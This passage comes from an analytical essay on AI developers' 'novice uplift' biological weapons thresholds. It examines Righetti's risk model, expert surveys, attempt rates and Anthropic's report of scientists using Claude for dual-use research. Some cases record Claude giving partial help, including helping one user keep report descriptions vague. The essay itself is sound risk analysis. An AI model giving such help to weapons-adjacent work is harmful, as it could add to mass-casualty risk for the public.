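| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 → 14,000 | 2,000 → 8,000 | 5,000 → 7,000 |

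The reviewers' baseline is close to Righetti's, but they expected AI to make less difference. The experts' medians imply that the capable pool would grow about fivefold and the chance of an epidemic threefold. Their median for deaths rises by only 40%, but this needn't mean any expert thought AI would add so little, because the medians without AI and with it may come from different experts.

Reviewers can also disagree sharply even when the medians agree. For some factors, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's. One reviewer wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor", while another suspected that AI would increase the danger more than most people think. They also disagreed about motives. Several thought people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to terrorism, and two thought the opposite.

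The uncertainty grew with each stage of the calculation. The high estimate was roughly ten times the low one for the number of capable people, about a hundred times for the chance of an epidemic, and nearly a thousand times for deaths. Each new factor adds its own uncertainty, and the later factors, such as how often people would try, are among the hardest to observe. An uplift trial can reduce only the uncertainty about the laboratory success rate, so even a perfect trial would leave most of this spread.

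The review is a useful check for gross errors, but it is weak evidence that the values are right. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own, so they may have stayed close to them. A larger survey, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), is a better check because its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters hadn't seen Righetti's estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was about 0.3% a year, rising to about 2% if AI passed a similar test. Both figures are twice Righetti's, which Righetti suggests is partly because the survey also covered laboratory accidents. However, the survey isn't fully independent of the model, because Righetti used it to help set several of the model's values.

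### Can anyone calculate the risk of terrorism?

Some risk specialists reject this kind of calculation altogether. The method comes from engineering, where analysts estimate how often a valve fails and multiply that by the chance that the backup fails too. Unlike a valve, an attacker can study the analysis and change plans in response.

The US Department of Homeland Security applied the method to bioterrorism in 2006, using a computer model that assessed the risk of deliberate release for each of 28 agents. In 2008, the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* objected that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like storms. It also called the precision of the model's epidemic simulations "illusory", because they were much more detailed than the data. The report advised the department not to base decisions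 on the model until it had fixed these and other faults. It argued that the probability of a terrorist choosing a given attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts should first work out what the attacker wants and can see, then derive the probability from that.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses an invented case to show how a calculation can go wrong even if every estimate in it is sound. An attacker can strike one of two ports. An attack would succeed 30% of the time at port A and 60% of the time at port B, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting them to 200,000 at each. Under the standard analysis, the defender expects an attack on B because it is the better target, and puts all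 the protection there.

The better choice changes if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker strikes B. Otherwise the attacker strikes A, with a 30% chance of success. Protecting only B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The standard analysis ignores what the attacker might learn, so a defender who follows it and protects only B saves 36,000 fewer lives on average.

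Publishing an estimate may even make it false. If attackers assume the defender is ready for the method ranked most likely, and avoid it for that reason, it becomes the method they are least likely to use.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Righetti's model, which estimates a total rather than which port to protect. But its attempt rates are the kind of input the National Research Council warned against. Righetti recognises that people may try more often when success becomes more likely, but handles this by doubling a number instead of modelling the decision. The true increase could be much larger. Attempts could also become less frequent, because AI helps people find things out, as research does for the attacker in Brown and Cox's example. There, an attack on either port is least likely when the attacker can learn the most about both, since some plans then turn out to be hopeless.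 Accurate advice from an AI model might likewise persuade some people to give up, while those who went ahead would succeed more often.

The National Research Council even recommended that the department remove the frequency of attacks from its model. That may be reasonable for a model meant mainly to rank 28 agents, but deriving a capability threshold from a limit on harm requires some attempt rate. The Council still held that probability theory was suited to the task, and that decision-makers need some sense of how large the probabilities are, even if nobody can predict them precisely.

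Brown and Cox are harsher about expert judgement. They cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that experts' predictions of what foreign leaders and combatants will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Tetlock has since studied people who forecast unusually well, and he co-wrote the survey by Williams and colleagues. But a good record on elections or wars, where outcomes are known within a year or two, is only modest evidence of skill at judging whether something happens once in a hundred years or once in a thousand, because nobody can check forecasts of such rare events in time to learn from them.

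Righetti accepts that the data are sparse, and defends the model mainly as a way to find out what people disagree about. If a critic says that attempts are ten times rarer than Righetti supposes, everyone can see that expected deaths past the threshold fall from 14,000 to 1,400 a year, and can look for evidence about attempts. A general claim that the danger is exaggerated is harder to answer. The review partly served this purpose by showing that the experts' lower estimate of AI's effect came largely from assuming a smaller pool of capable people, which laboratory trials can help to measure. Of the model's factors, Righetti rates the evidence strongest for the number of people and the severity of epidemics, and weakest for how often people would try and whether a known virus would spread.

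I find this defence convincing when people disagree about a factor's value, but weaker when they doubt the formula itself. One reviewer complained that the process seemed to compound errors, adding, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Righetti asked for a separate final answer to catch such doubts, and several reviewers' answers did differ somewhat from the formula's result. But a final answer doesn't show which part of the formula a person rejects. For example, someone who expects governments to clamp down after the first serious attempt would find no factor in the model to change.

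## Who counts as a novice, and how many are there?

Righetti estimates that about 20 million people worldwide have the basic training that the developers' triggers describe and could afford the equipment. Hardly any of them would ever attack anyone, but they matter to the risk because there are so many of them. The case for a novice trigger therefore depends heavily on this number.

The 20 million are people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, which is also Anthropic's example of a "basic technical background". Degrees are convenient to count because governments publish figures on graduates every year. There are no such figures for people who could learn to handle a virus.

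### From American graduates to a world population

Righetti starts with the United States, where the data are good. American universities award about 2.1 million bachelor's degrees a year, roughly 435,000 of them in STEM. They also award about 10,000 doctorates in biology, but many of those involve no laboratory work, so Righetti counts only the 2,600 or so in fields likely to teach the relevant skills. For everyone else, Righetti uses 4 million, roughly the number of Americans in each year of age.

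People aged 20 to 64 span 45 yearly graduating classes. The older classes were smaller, since universities in the late 1970s produced only 35–40% as many of these graduates as they do now. Skills also go out of date, and a biologist's specialised skills do so faster than those from a general degree. To account for both, Righetti counts the 45 classes as 25 classes of today's size for STEM graduates and 16 for biologists.

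An attacker would also need money for equipment, about $30,000 by Righetti's best guess. Figures on Americans' wealth and income suggest that about three-quarters have more than $10,000 to spend and half have more than $100,000. Graduates tend to be richer than average, but terrorists tend to be young and so poorer. Righetti makes only about half the adjustment for youth that this pattern suggests, because two of the best-known lone attackers were older. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was between 35 and 55 during his attacks, and Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001, was 55. Righetti therefore assumes that 60% of graduates could afford the equipment.

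The United States has a twenty-fifth of the world's population but a much larger share of the people with both a suitable degree and enough money. For example, it awards about a third of the world's doctorates in virology and has about a third of the top 2,000 universities. Righetti therefore multiplies the number of American graduates by 3.5, not 25, to estimate the worldwide total.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
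|---|---|---|---|
| Americans per yearly class | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
| × classes of working age, adjusted | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| × share with enough money | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| × scaling to the world | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| **Product** | **87,000** | **23 million** | **192 million** |
| Righetti's final estimate | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Range | 40,000–400,000 | 10–40 million | 100–400 million |

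The final figure for biologists is well above the product because Righetti adjusted it after comparing the results with private estimates, including one from a consultancy that used data such as the number of journal articles published in each country. Outsiders can't check that adjustment.

The size of a group also means little without its success rate. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist whose estimate Righetti cites, counted only people who already have all the necessary skills, and estimated that the United States produces about 500 of them a year. Multiplying that by the 20 yearly classes Esvelt assumed, and by three to include the rest of the world, gives 30,000 people. Righetti counts five times as many biologists but assumes a 20% success rate in the laboratory, which also gives 30,000.

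The same applies to the difference in the developers' wording. OpenAI requires a novice to have a *relevant* technical background, which would exclude many mathematicians and engineers from the 20 million. But those excluded would mostly be the people least likely to succeed, so the number of capable people would fall by much less than the total.

### Sorting people by money, persistence or access

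The triggers set no wealth requirement, but Righetti's wealth test excludes most of the people they describe. Righetti cites an estimate that there are 11 times as many STEM graduates worldwide as in America. Without a wealth test or an allowance for faded skills, the total would be about 435,000 × 28 × 11, or 134 million people. The factor of 28 allows for smaller classes in the past. The total is probably too high, because universities in China and India have grown faster than American ones. On these figures, only about one in seven of the people the triggers describe could afford to act on a model's advice.

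Cheaper equipment would therefore enlarge the group, mainly in poorer countries. In the United States, cutting the cost from $100,000 to $10,000 would raise the share who can pay only from half to three-quarters. Several people could also pool their savings, which is one reason the words "or groups" in Anthropic's trigger matter.

Persistence may matter more than a degree. Of 1,000 STEM graduates who put in at least a month of work, Righetti expects about 320 to last three months, 160 to last six and 80 to last a year. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median estimate of a graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Putting these together gives:

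- 160 people who stop between three and six months: 1.3 successes;
- 80 people who stop between six months and a year: 2.8 successes;
- 80 people who last a year or more: 5.6 successes.

The total is 9.7 successes, or about 1%, which is Righetti's baseline success rate for the whole group. More than half of the successes come from the 8% who kept going for a year. (Righetti puts their share at 63%.)

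On this view, the most dangerous novices today are the unusually persistent ones, and AI could add to the danger by making persistence less necessary. If a model let people achieve in three months what now takes a year, all 320 who last three months would have a 7% chance, and successes would rise from about 10 to 22. If the model instead doubled the chances of only the 80 most persistent people, successes would rise to about 15. Righetti concludes that AI could not raise the novices' success rate by much unless it helped people who now give up after three to six months. But the evidence on persistence is thin. It comes from forecasts and from a few dozen terrorist plots, many of which ended in arrest, with data on diets and New Year's resolutions as a rough check.

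Classifying people by laboratory access would change the groups again. Righetti counts a mathematician with no laboratory experience as a STEM graduate and puts an experienced laboratory technician without a degree among the "others". Yet a World Health Organization working group concluded in 2015 that a skilled technician could recreate a dangerous virus with sustained effort. Righetti considered whether biologists' access to laboratories through their jobs would lower their costs, but judged the effect too small to include.

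Access gives insiders more than free equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that they can also bypass the checks on who may use materials and the monitoring of what they do, which makes safeguards inside an AI model less effective against them. Ivins, an anthrax researcher, would have been such an insider, and he fits no description of a novice.

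### Most dangerous person, most dangerous group

In Righetti's baseline, biologists account for 0.0060 of the 0.0081 attacks expected each year, or 74%. The table shows the same calculation for the other groups and for a world in which AI has reached Righetti's threshold.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year, baseline | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| **Share of attacks** | **74%** | **19%** | **6%** |
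| Attacks per year, AI at the threshold | 0.0121 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 |
| **Share of attacks** | **21%** | **60%** | **18%** |
| Share of the increase | 12% | 67% | 20% |

(Because of rounding, the shares don't add up to exactly 100%.)

Without AI's help, the average biologist in the model is about 500 times as likely as the average STEM graduate to carry out an attack. At the capability threshold, the biologist is still about 47 times as likely, but graduates become the larger source of attacks because there are 133 of them for every biologist. The novice trigger therefore makes sense because the group is so large, even though it leaves out the individually more dangerous experts.

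If nothing else changed, graduates would overtake biologists once the graduates' laboratory success rate rose from 1% to about 4%, well before the threshold. The figure is still about 4% if AI also doubles the biologists' success rate and the graduates' attempt rate, as Righetti assumes, because the two changes cancel.

These shares are uncertain. Biologists' share of baseline attacks runs from 44% to 89% within Righetti's range for the number of biologists, and would be 63% without the private adjustment to that number. Their share depends even more on the assumption that they are ten times as likely as STEM graduates to attempt an attack. If all three groups were equally likely to try, biologists would account for only 16% of baseline attacks. At the threshold, STEM graduates' share runs from 43% to 75% within the range for their number.

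The trigger could also describe the wrong group if AI became much more helpful. Righetti assumes that, at the threshold, people without a science degree would succeed in the laboratory only 1% of the time, compared with 11% for science graduates. Chan and colleagues give some reason to expect such a gap. They suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. But if a model raised everyone's success rate to 11%, people without a science degree would account for about 0.114 attacks a year, or 71% of a much larger total. A science degree would then no longer be a useful way to identify the dangerous group.

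### Experts, organised groups and states

Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes two ways AI could make biological weapons more dangerous. It could give more people abilities that only experts have now, or it could increase how much harm the most capable people can do. Anthropic's novice row corresponds roughly to the first, and its row on novel weapons to the second.

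A group that wants a *known* weapon and already has trained scientists, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, fits neither row well. Aum spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, and more than five people worked on them, so it also falls outside Righetti's model. Its lead biologist had a doctorate in virology but, according to Sandbrink, still failed in the laboratory, partly because he misunderstood the agent he was working with and partly because he couldn't make a written procedure work. Sandbrink thinks a chatbot might have helped with both problems, and makes a similar suggestion about al-Qaeda's lead scientist, a microbiologist who specialised in food production.

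Developers can reply that the novice threshold covers groups like Aum indirectly, because a model able to guide a graduate through the work could also guide a virologist. That is probably right for a model that has reached the threshold. But a weaker model might help a trained scientist work in a neighbouring field while being nearly useless to a graduate. It would add to the danger from experts before anyone judged it to have reached the novice threshold.

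The usual reason for concentrating on novices is that they have the most to gain. Righetti cites an assessment by Rose and colleagues in which twelve experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success, compared with 55–75% for highly skilled individuals. Someone with a two-in-three chance of success can't double it. States need a chatbot's advice even less, since some have run weapons programmes with thousands of staff. Chan and colleagues accept that states would gain less in relative terms, but argue that even a modest improvement could matter more for states, because they can combine it with specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories. They recommend measuring uplift separately for each kind of attacker.

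The harm from ignoring experts also depends on how the safeguards work. Suppose they stopped AI from giving any help to STEM graduates and "others" but did nothing about biologists. In Righetti's model, this would prevent 88% of the attacks that AI adds, but attacks would still be about 75% more frequent than without AI.

### The researchers in Anthropic's threat report

So far, the evidence from actual misuse concerns trained people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could also support a weapons programme. The people involved were all working scientists.

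In one case, researchers sought funding to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how a bird virus adapts to mammals. A third user had Claude draft a grant application in about an hour for research at a state-associated laboratory into how certain viruses disable immune defences. A fourth, in a state-supported programme, was looking for painkillers and other medicines in animal venoms. The fifth was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep some descriptions in progress reports vague.

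Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these people intended harm. The work could have served medicine, defence or weapons, and the company says nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical areas. The scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic also had to infer how far some of the work had gone. It thought the group studying the bird virus probably had samples, for example, because of the labels on its data. Outsiders can't investigate further because the company withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

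Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* repeats the caveat about intent, but its headline overstates the blocking. Claude gave at least some help in all five cases. In the bird virus case, Anthropic judged this help limited and largely clerical, because its safeguards had confined the researcher to weaker models.

None of the five cases involved a novice, but this is weak evidence against the novice trigger because the cases are a poor sample of the people who might misuse AI. Anthropic chose them from the "most notable and novel" activity it had found, and says they are not typical. It also looks for misuse in places where it will mostly find professionals. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic regards open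 malice as a sign that a user isn't very sophisticated, but a novice who openly asks for a weapon would probably be refused at once, and the conversation might never become a case study.

Anthropic's report would include few novices, if any, even if Righetti's model were exactly right. At the attempt rate Righetti assumes once AI is helpful, 20 million graduates would make an average of 1.2 serious attempts a year, or 0.8 in the eight months the report covers. Even if every one of them had used Claude, and Anthropic had caught and published every case, there would have been a 45% chance that the report contained no novices. Their absence is therefore weak evidence against the trigger, and the report provides no evidence for it.

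The cases are stronger evidence against the assumption that trained people have little use for AI. These scientists went to some trouble to use Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic's filters let most of the work on toxins through by design, because they were meant to keep novices from making known weapons. The company had aimed its earlier safeguards mainly at novices because tests showed that its models were far from able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. It has since restricted a wide range of biological questions on its strongest models, and now argues that it can safely offer advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

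## How often would such people attempt an attack?

Almost no science graduate will ever spend a month trying to make a virus that could kill thousands of people, but an estimate of the danger depends on whether the yearly rate is one in a million or one in a billion. Righetti uses 0.03 attempts per million STEM graduates a year, or one in 33 million, with a range from a tenth of that to ten times as much. Expected deaths are proportional to the attempt rate, so this range alone could change the estimate a hundredfold.

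### The record of past attempts

In a University of Maryland database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots, Righetti counts 48 cases from 1993 to 2024 in which people pursued biological agents. In 35 of them the agent was a toxin, a poison that a living thing produces and that doesn't spread from person to person. Only 13 involved anything else. Toxin cases still occur. Phillips (2026) reported in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* that a federal grand jury indicted a 34-year-old man in October for possessing the toxin ricin.

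Even terrorists who wanted mass murder concentrated on agents that don't cause epidemics, according to a history by W. Seth Carus that Righetti cites. Righetti also cites a 2022 review by Tin and colleagues for the claim that terrorists have never successfully used an infectious pathogen. "Infectious" must mean contagious here, since the anthrax letters of 2001 infected people and killed five of them. Chemical attacks have often disappointed their planners too. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of crude chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, said the deaths came from the blasts, not the chlorine.

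The database is more likely to include plots that progressed than plots that didn't. It classes only three events as "proto-plots", or early plans, which Righetti considers implausibly few.

### From past cases to a rate

To turn such a record into a rate, forecasters often use a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one they are worried about. They count the events and divide by person-years, the number of people who could have caused them times the number of years. If twenty million graduates made six attempts in thirty years, the rate would be six per 600 million person-years, or 0.01 per million. Choosing the class is the hard part, because nobody has carried out the exact attack in question, and the wider the class, the less its members resemble that attack.

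Righetti first counts 13 people who pursued living agents. The education of about half of them is unknown, but at least half of the rest had a degree. If that holds for all 13, six or seven were graduates, and the rate is about 0.01 per million. But most of them weren't trying to start an epidemic. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who compiled many of the cases, judged which groups would have pursued an epidemic agent if modern biology had made one obtainable. Hadshar found one strong candidate, the cult Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, and estimated a total of about 2.5 cases involving graduates between 1970 and 2024, which is a rate of about 0.002 per million.

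Plots to assassinate the US president are another class of attack that is rare, takes planning and tends to become public. There have been 32 since the Second World War, among an adult population that averaged about 175 million. That comes to one plot per 400 million adult-years, or 0.0025 per million.

A third method starts with the number of people whose beliefs might justify causing an epidemic. Righetti estimates, largely from the size of online forums, that about 450,000 Americans have apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmental sympathies of this kind. Righetti then estimates how many hold these beliefs in a violent form, how many of those would act in a given year and how many would choose an epidemic. The median result is one attempt in ten years among all American adults. Righetti treats this as a lower bound because people also kill for other reasons. Bruce Ivins, for instance,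 may have sent the anthrax letters to win support for his vaccine research.

Williams and colleagues asked their forecasters what share of each group would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon. The central answer was 0.1 per million for people without expertise and 10 per million for biologists, but individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Two forecasters' answers implied one in a thousand, which would mean 150 plots a year even if they meant only biologists. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question and treats the survey as an upper bound.

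The table compares the results for STEM graduates, in attempts per million people a year. The last column uses the more detailed calculations in Righetti's appendix.

| Method | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Past biological cases | 0.01 | 0.002–0.01 |
| Plots against US presidents | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Extremist beliefs | at least 0.00002–0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Survey | at most 0.01–100 | 0.1 |
| **Chosen value** | **0.03** | **0.001** |

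Two figures in the main text appear to be mistakes. The figure for presidents divides all 32 plots by 400 million person-years, but the rate in the appendix is one plot per 400 million person-years, so the figure is about 32 times too high. The figure for past cases divides two events in thirty years by 200 million person-years. Twenty million graduates over thirty years make 600 million person-years, so the rate should be 0.003 per million person-years. The appendix does give a rate of 0.01, but it uses a broader count that includes everyone who pursued a living agent.

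These errors may have affected the model. It uses a value of 0.03, the geometric midpoint of 0.01 and 0.1. The geometric midpoint of the corrected figures would be about 0.003. Righetti also considers epidemic terrorism at least ten times rarer than mass shootings, of which the United States had 845 between 1976 and 2018. A tenth of that rate is about 0.008 per million, well below the model's 0.03.

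If the two less-trained groups were ten times less likely to attempt an attack than Righetti assumes, and the rate for biologists stayed the same, biologists would account for 73% of attacks even at the threshold, and for more than half of the attacks that AI adds. The novice trigger would then be based on the wrong group. The record can't rule this out, because at the rate Righetti assumes for biologists, 150,000 of them would make only 1.4 attempts in thirty years, so one or two known cases would be unsurprising.

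### How little two cases can show

Even a perfect record would leave the true rate very uncertain, because the events are so few. If attempts occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *m*, the chance of seeing exactly two is *m*² × e^(−*m*) ÷ 2. Suppose there really were two attempts by graduates in the last thirty years:

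| True rate | Expected in 30 years | Chance of exactly two |
|---|---|---|
| One every 100 years | 0.3 | 3% |
| One every 15 years | 2 | 27% |
| One every 5 years | 6 | 4% |

The best guess is one attempt every 15 years, but a rate of one a century fits the record almost as well as a rate of one every 5 years. A standard 90% confidence interval runs from one attempt every 84 years to one every 5.

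The model's rate of 0.03 attempts per million graduates per year is outside that interval. At that rate, 20 million graduates would make 18 attempts in thirty years. If every attempt became public, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about 3 in a million. The rate is plausible only if most attempts stay hidden. If one in nine became public, we would expect to see two.

Righetti gives some reason to believe that some attempts never become public. American police forces have no general duty to report the ideological plots they stop, and may prefer not to publicise them. There have been about eight public incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years, yet some specialists told Righetti they felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If so, fewer than one in thirty cases become public. But these are impressions that outsiders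 can't check. Government agencies could probably narrow the range more than any further study of public cases could.

The Poisson calculation also assumes a steady rate, but terrorism tends to come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. If a wave of ten bioterrorism attempts came once a century on average, the long-run rate would be one attempt every ten years, but 74% of thirty-year periods would contain no wave. A quiet period is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the Poisson calculation implies.

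### Why so few people try, and why more might

The United States has 5 to 8 homicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly 2,000 times the rate at which graduates in the model attempt to cause an epidemic. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that the motive is exceptionally rare, but several thought an attempt could happen once in a generation.

Such attempts are rare partly because most terrorists aren't trying to kill as many people as possible. They want attention for a cause, and a bomb or an assassination gets it with much less work. A contagious disease would also spread to the attacker's own side. When al-Qaeda and Islamic State sought unconventional weapons, they had scientists work on chemicals and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. Terrorists also tend to avoid unproven methods. Lone actors usually choose simple plots, and even al-Qaeda's leaders at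 first doubted the plan for the 11 September 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity.

The attempt rate depends on the least typical terrorists, but these arguments describe the typical one. Some doomsday cults and some people who think humans should stop reproducing would see mass death as the goal of an attack. A person acting alone has fewer allies whom the attack might harm. Righetti cites online groups whose members discuss using disease and accept that it would kill indiscriminately. The lack of a precedent could attract someone who wants to shock, and al-Qaeda did eventually carry out its complicated plan.

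Imitation could also make attempts more common. Some studies suggest that news coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them, and a widely reported virus might inspire several people at once. The best test so far is COVID-19, which showed the whole world what a virus can do. Research that Righetti cites found that the pandemic didn't seem to increase al-Qaeda's or Islamic State's interest in biological weapons. But both organisations have an in-group to protect, so this finding is less reassuring about loners.

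These arguments explain why the rate is low but don't quantify it. They suggest that the lone actors in Righetti's model have less reason to avoid contagious agents than the organised groups that make up much of the historical record. A rate based on those groups could therefore be too low for lone actors, although lone actors are also the people most drawn to simple methods.

### Most would-be attackers give up

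Fewer people would persist with an attempt for two years than for five weeks. Righetti estimates that about half of those still trying drop out with each doubling of the time needed, so the share of starters who remain after *t* months is about 1/*t*.

This curve is a compromise between several small sets of evidence. Hadshar estimated how long planning took in 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and found that at least 46% lasted three months and 23% a year. In 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives, at least 67% lasted three months but only 7% a year. Police cut many of these plots short, so some plotters might have continued longer. But people who lose interest after a few weeks rarely appear in databases, which makes plotters as a whole look more persistent than they are. The survey answers show a similar decline, with about half of plotters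 lasting three months and 8% a year.

The last section used this curve to show that most successes without AI come from the few who try for at least a year. That result depends on how steeply the curve falls. At the slow end of Righetti's range, 29% of starters last a year, and the survey's success rates imply that 2.6% of all starters would succeed in the laboratory. At the fast end, 2% last a year, and 0.4% of all starters would succeed.

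The curve also shows that AI couldn't reach the threshold by helping only the people who last a year. The threshold requires 11% of all graduates who try for at least a month to succeed in the laboratory, but only 8% of them last a year. Even if AI guaranteed success for that 8% and helped nobody else, the overall rate would be just over 8%. If everyone who lasted three months had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be about 34% to reach the threshold.

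A lack of persistence might also explain why the public record contains only two cases. The model implies 18 attempts by graduates over thirty years, but only about 1.4 of them would last a year or more. If shorter attempts usually leave no trace, two recorded cases is about what we should expect, and the model's high attempt rate could be right. The 16 or so shorter attempts would add little to the danger today, because people who give up that early hardly ever succeed. But a fast and effective AI tutor could turn those attempts into attacks. The estimate of AI's effect therefore depends heavily on how many people have tried briefly and stopped, which nobody has counted.

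### People who have consulted AI

Some of these people could show up in chat logs, because asking a chatbot for help leaves a record even if the plan goes no further. Little of this evidence is public so far, and the recent cases closest to what developers worry about each differ from it in an important way.

PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a Charlotte man alleges that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him. The police have investigated. Even if the allegation is true, this was an ordinary plot to murder one person. It would be relevant to a trigger that counted any chemical harm, but not to Anthropic's, which requires the potential for catastrophic damage.

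Righetti gives the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, as an example of an extremist experimenting with AI. The bomber believed that people should not have children, one of the beliefs that might motivate someone to start an epidemic. The case supports both sides of the argument about motives, because a person with such beliefs did turn to violence and did consult AI, but he chose a simple method, explosives.

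The scientists in Anthropic's September report, described in the last section, had no known intent to cause harm. Anthropic also wrote there that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that its platform might have been misused for biological weapons. Any earlier cases in company records would therefore have become public only if they reached a court or a reporter.

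Because the expected numbers are so small, a few confirmed attempts would be much stronger evidence about the rate than a year with none. The model's rate without AI is 0.6 attempts a year by graduates, so 55% of years would have none. Three confirmed attempts in one year would have only a 2% chance at that rate, so they would be good evidence that the true rate is higher or has risen. The rate could rise without a new kind of terrorist. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI will mainly reinforce existing trends, including violence by lone actors.

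### Can harm be substantial if attempts are rare?

Anthropic doesn't estimate an attempt rate. In its February risk report, it observes that people with modest resources "sometimes attempt mass murder" and argues that they might kill far more with a chemical or biological weapon. This suggests basing an estimate on mass murderers, a much larger group than past bioterrorists. The United States had 158 public mass shootings between 1976 and 2018. If one in a hundred of the attackers had tried to make a pathogen instead, there would have been an attempt about every 27 years in that country alone. The one-in-a-hundred share is invented, and the true share could be far smaller, since a shooting takes much less preparation and many attackers would not want to spend months in a laboratory.

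The company still argues mainly from severity, saying that expected harm is substantial "even if the overall rate of attempts is relatively small". Righetti's model gives some idea of how small that rate could be for this argument to hold. In the model, AI at the threshold adds 24,000 deaths a year, an annual risk of about 3 in a million for each person in the world. With a tenth as many attempts, the risk would be 0.3 in a million, which British nuclear regulators would call broadly acceptable. The average epidemic would then have to kill 25 million people instead of 2.5 million to bring the expected harm back to its original level.

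The argument is strongest for pandemics, which Anthropic says it is prioritising for now, and much weaker for chemical weapons. Anthropic expects that a chemical catastrophe would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to notice before the total harm became catastrophic. If attempts are rare, such a series is very unlikely, so the chemical part of the trigger needs a different justification.

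## Does AI help add attackers, or only make them more likely to succeed?

"Uplift" can refer to three different changes. AI could increase the number of people who would succeed if they tried, lead more people to try, or improve the odds for people who would have tried anyway. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" doesn't distinguish between these, although the three changes can add very different numbers of attacks.

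Suppose a country has a million science graduates, and AI raises the number who could make a certain weapon from 10,000 to 110,000 (these figures are invented). If none of the million ever tries, AI adds 100,000 capable people but no attacks. If one typical graduate tries each year, with or without AI, the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.11 a year, entirely because AI improves the odds for someone who would have tried anyway. If AI also leads a second typical graduate to try each year, the expected number of successes rises to 0.22 a year.

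How many attacks AI help adds depends largely on whether the people who try are typical. If they would lose interest after three weeks regardless of help, they would fail just as before, and the number of people capable of an attack could grow elevenfold without any additional attacks. An uplift trial measures that growth among volunteers, who may have little in common with would-be attackers.

### Able people and willing people

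Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that AI could give people who already want to commit mass murder the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon. Few people today have the expertise to make any given weapon of this kind, and even fewer also want to use it. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. If AI could do the coaching instead, anyone with access to it would have an expert adviser. Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, so his argument also suggests what danger their designers had in mind.

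He had made the same case three months earlier in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which cites an estimate that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus. Others put the number much lower. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera's study based on interviews with people who have long laboratory experience, reports two specialists' estimates of the number of capable people at American universities. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 and the other 40 to 70.

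A rough calculation shows why the overlap matters. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world want to start an epidemic (another invented figure). If skill and intent are unrelated, and 30,000 of the world's 8 billion people have the skill, the expected number of people with both is about 0.004. If AI gave the skill to one in a hundred of those 1,000, the number would rise to ten, even though no more people wanted to start an epidemic than before.

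The number of attempts could still rise. Some of the 1,000 may do nothing today because they expect to fail, and would try if AI gave them a realistic chance. Records of past attempts don't include these people, so an attempt rate based on those records may be too low if AI makes the work easier.

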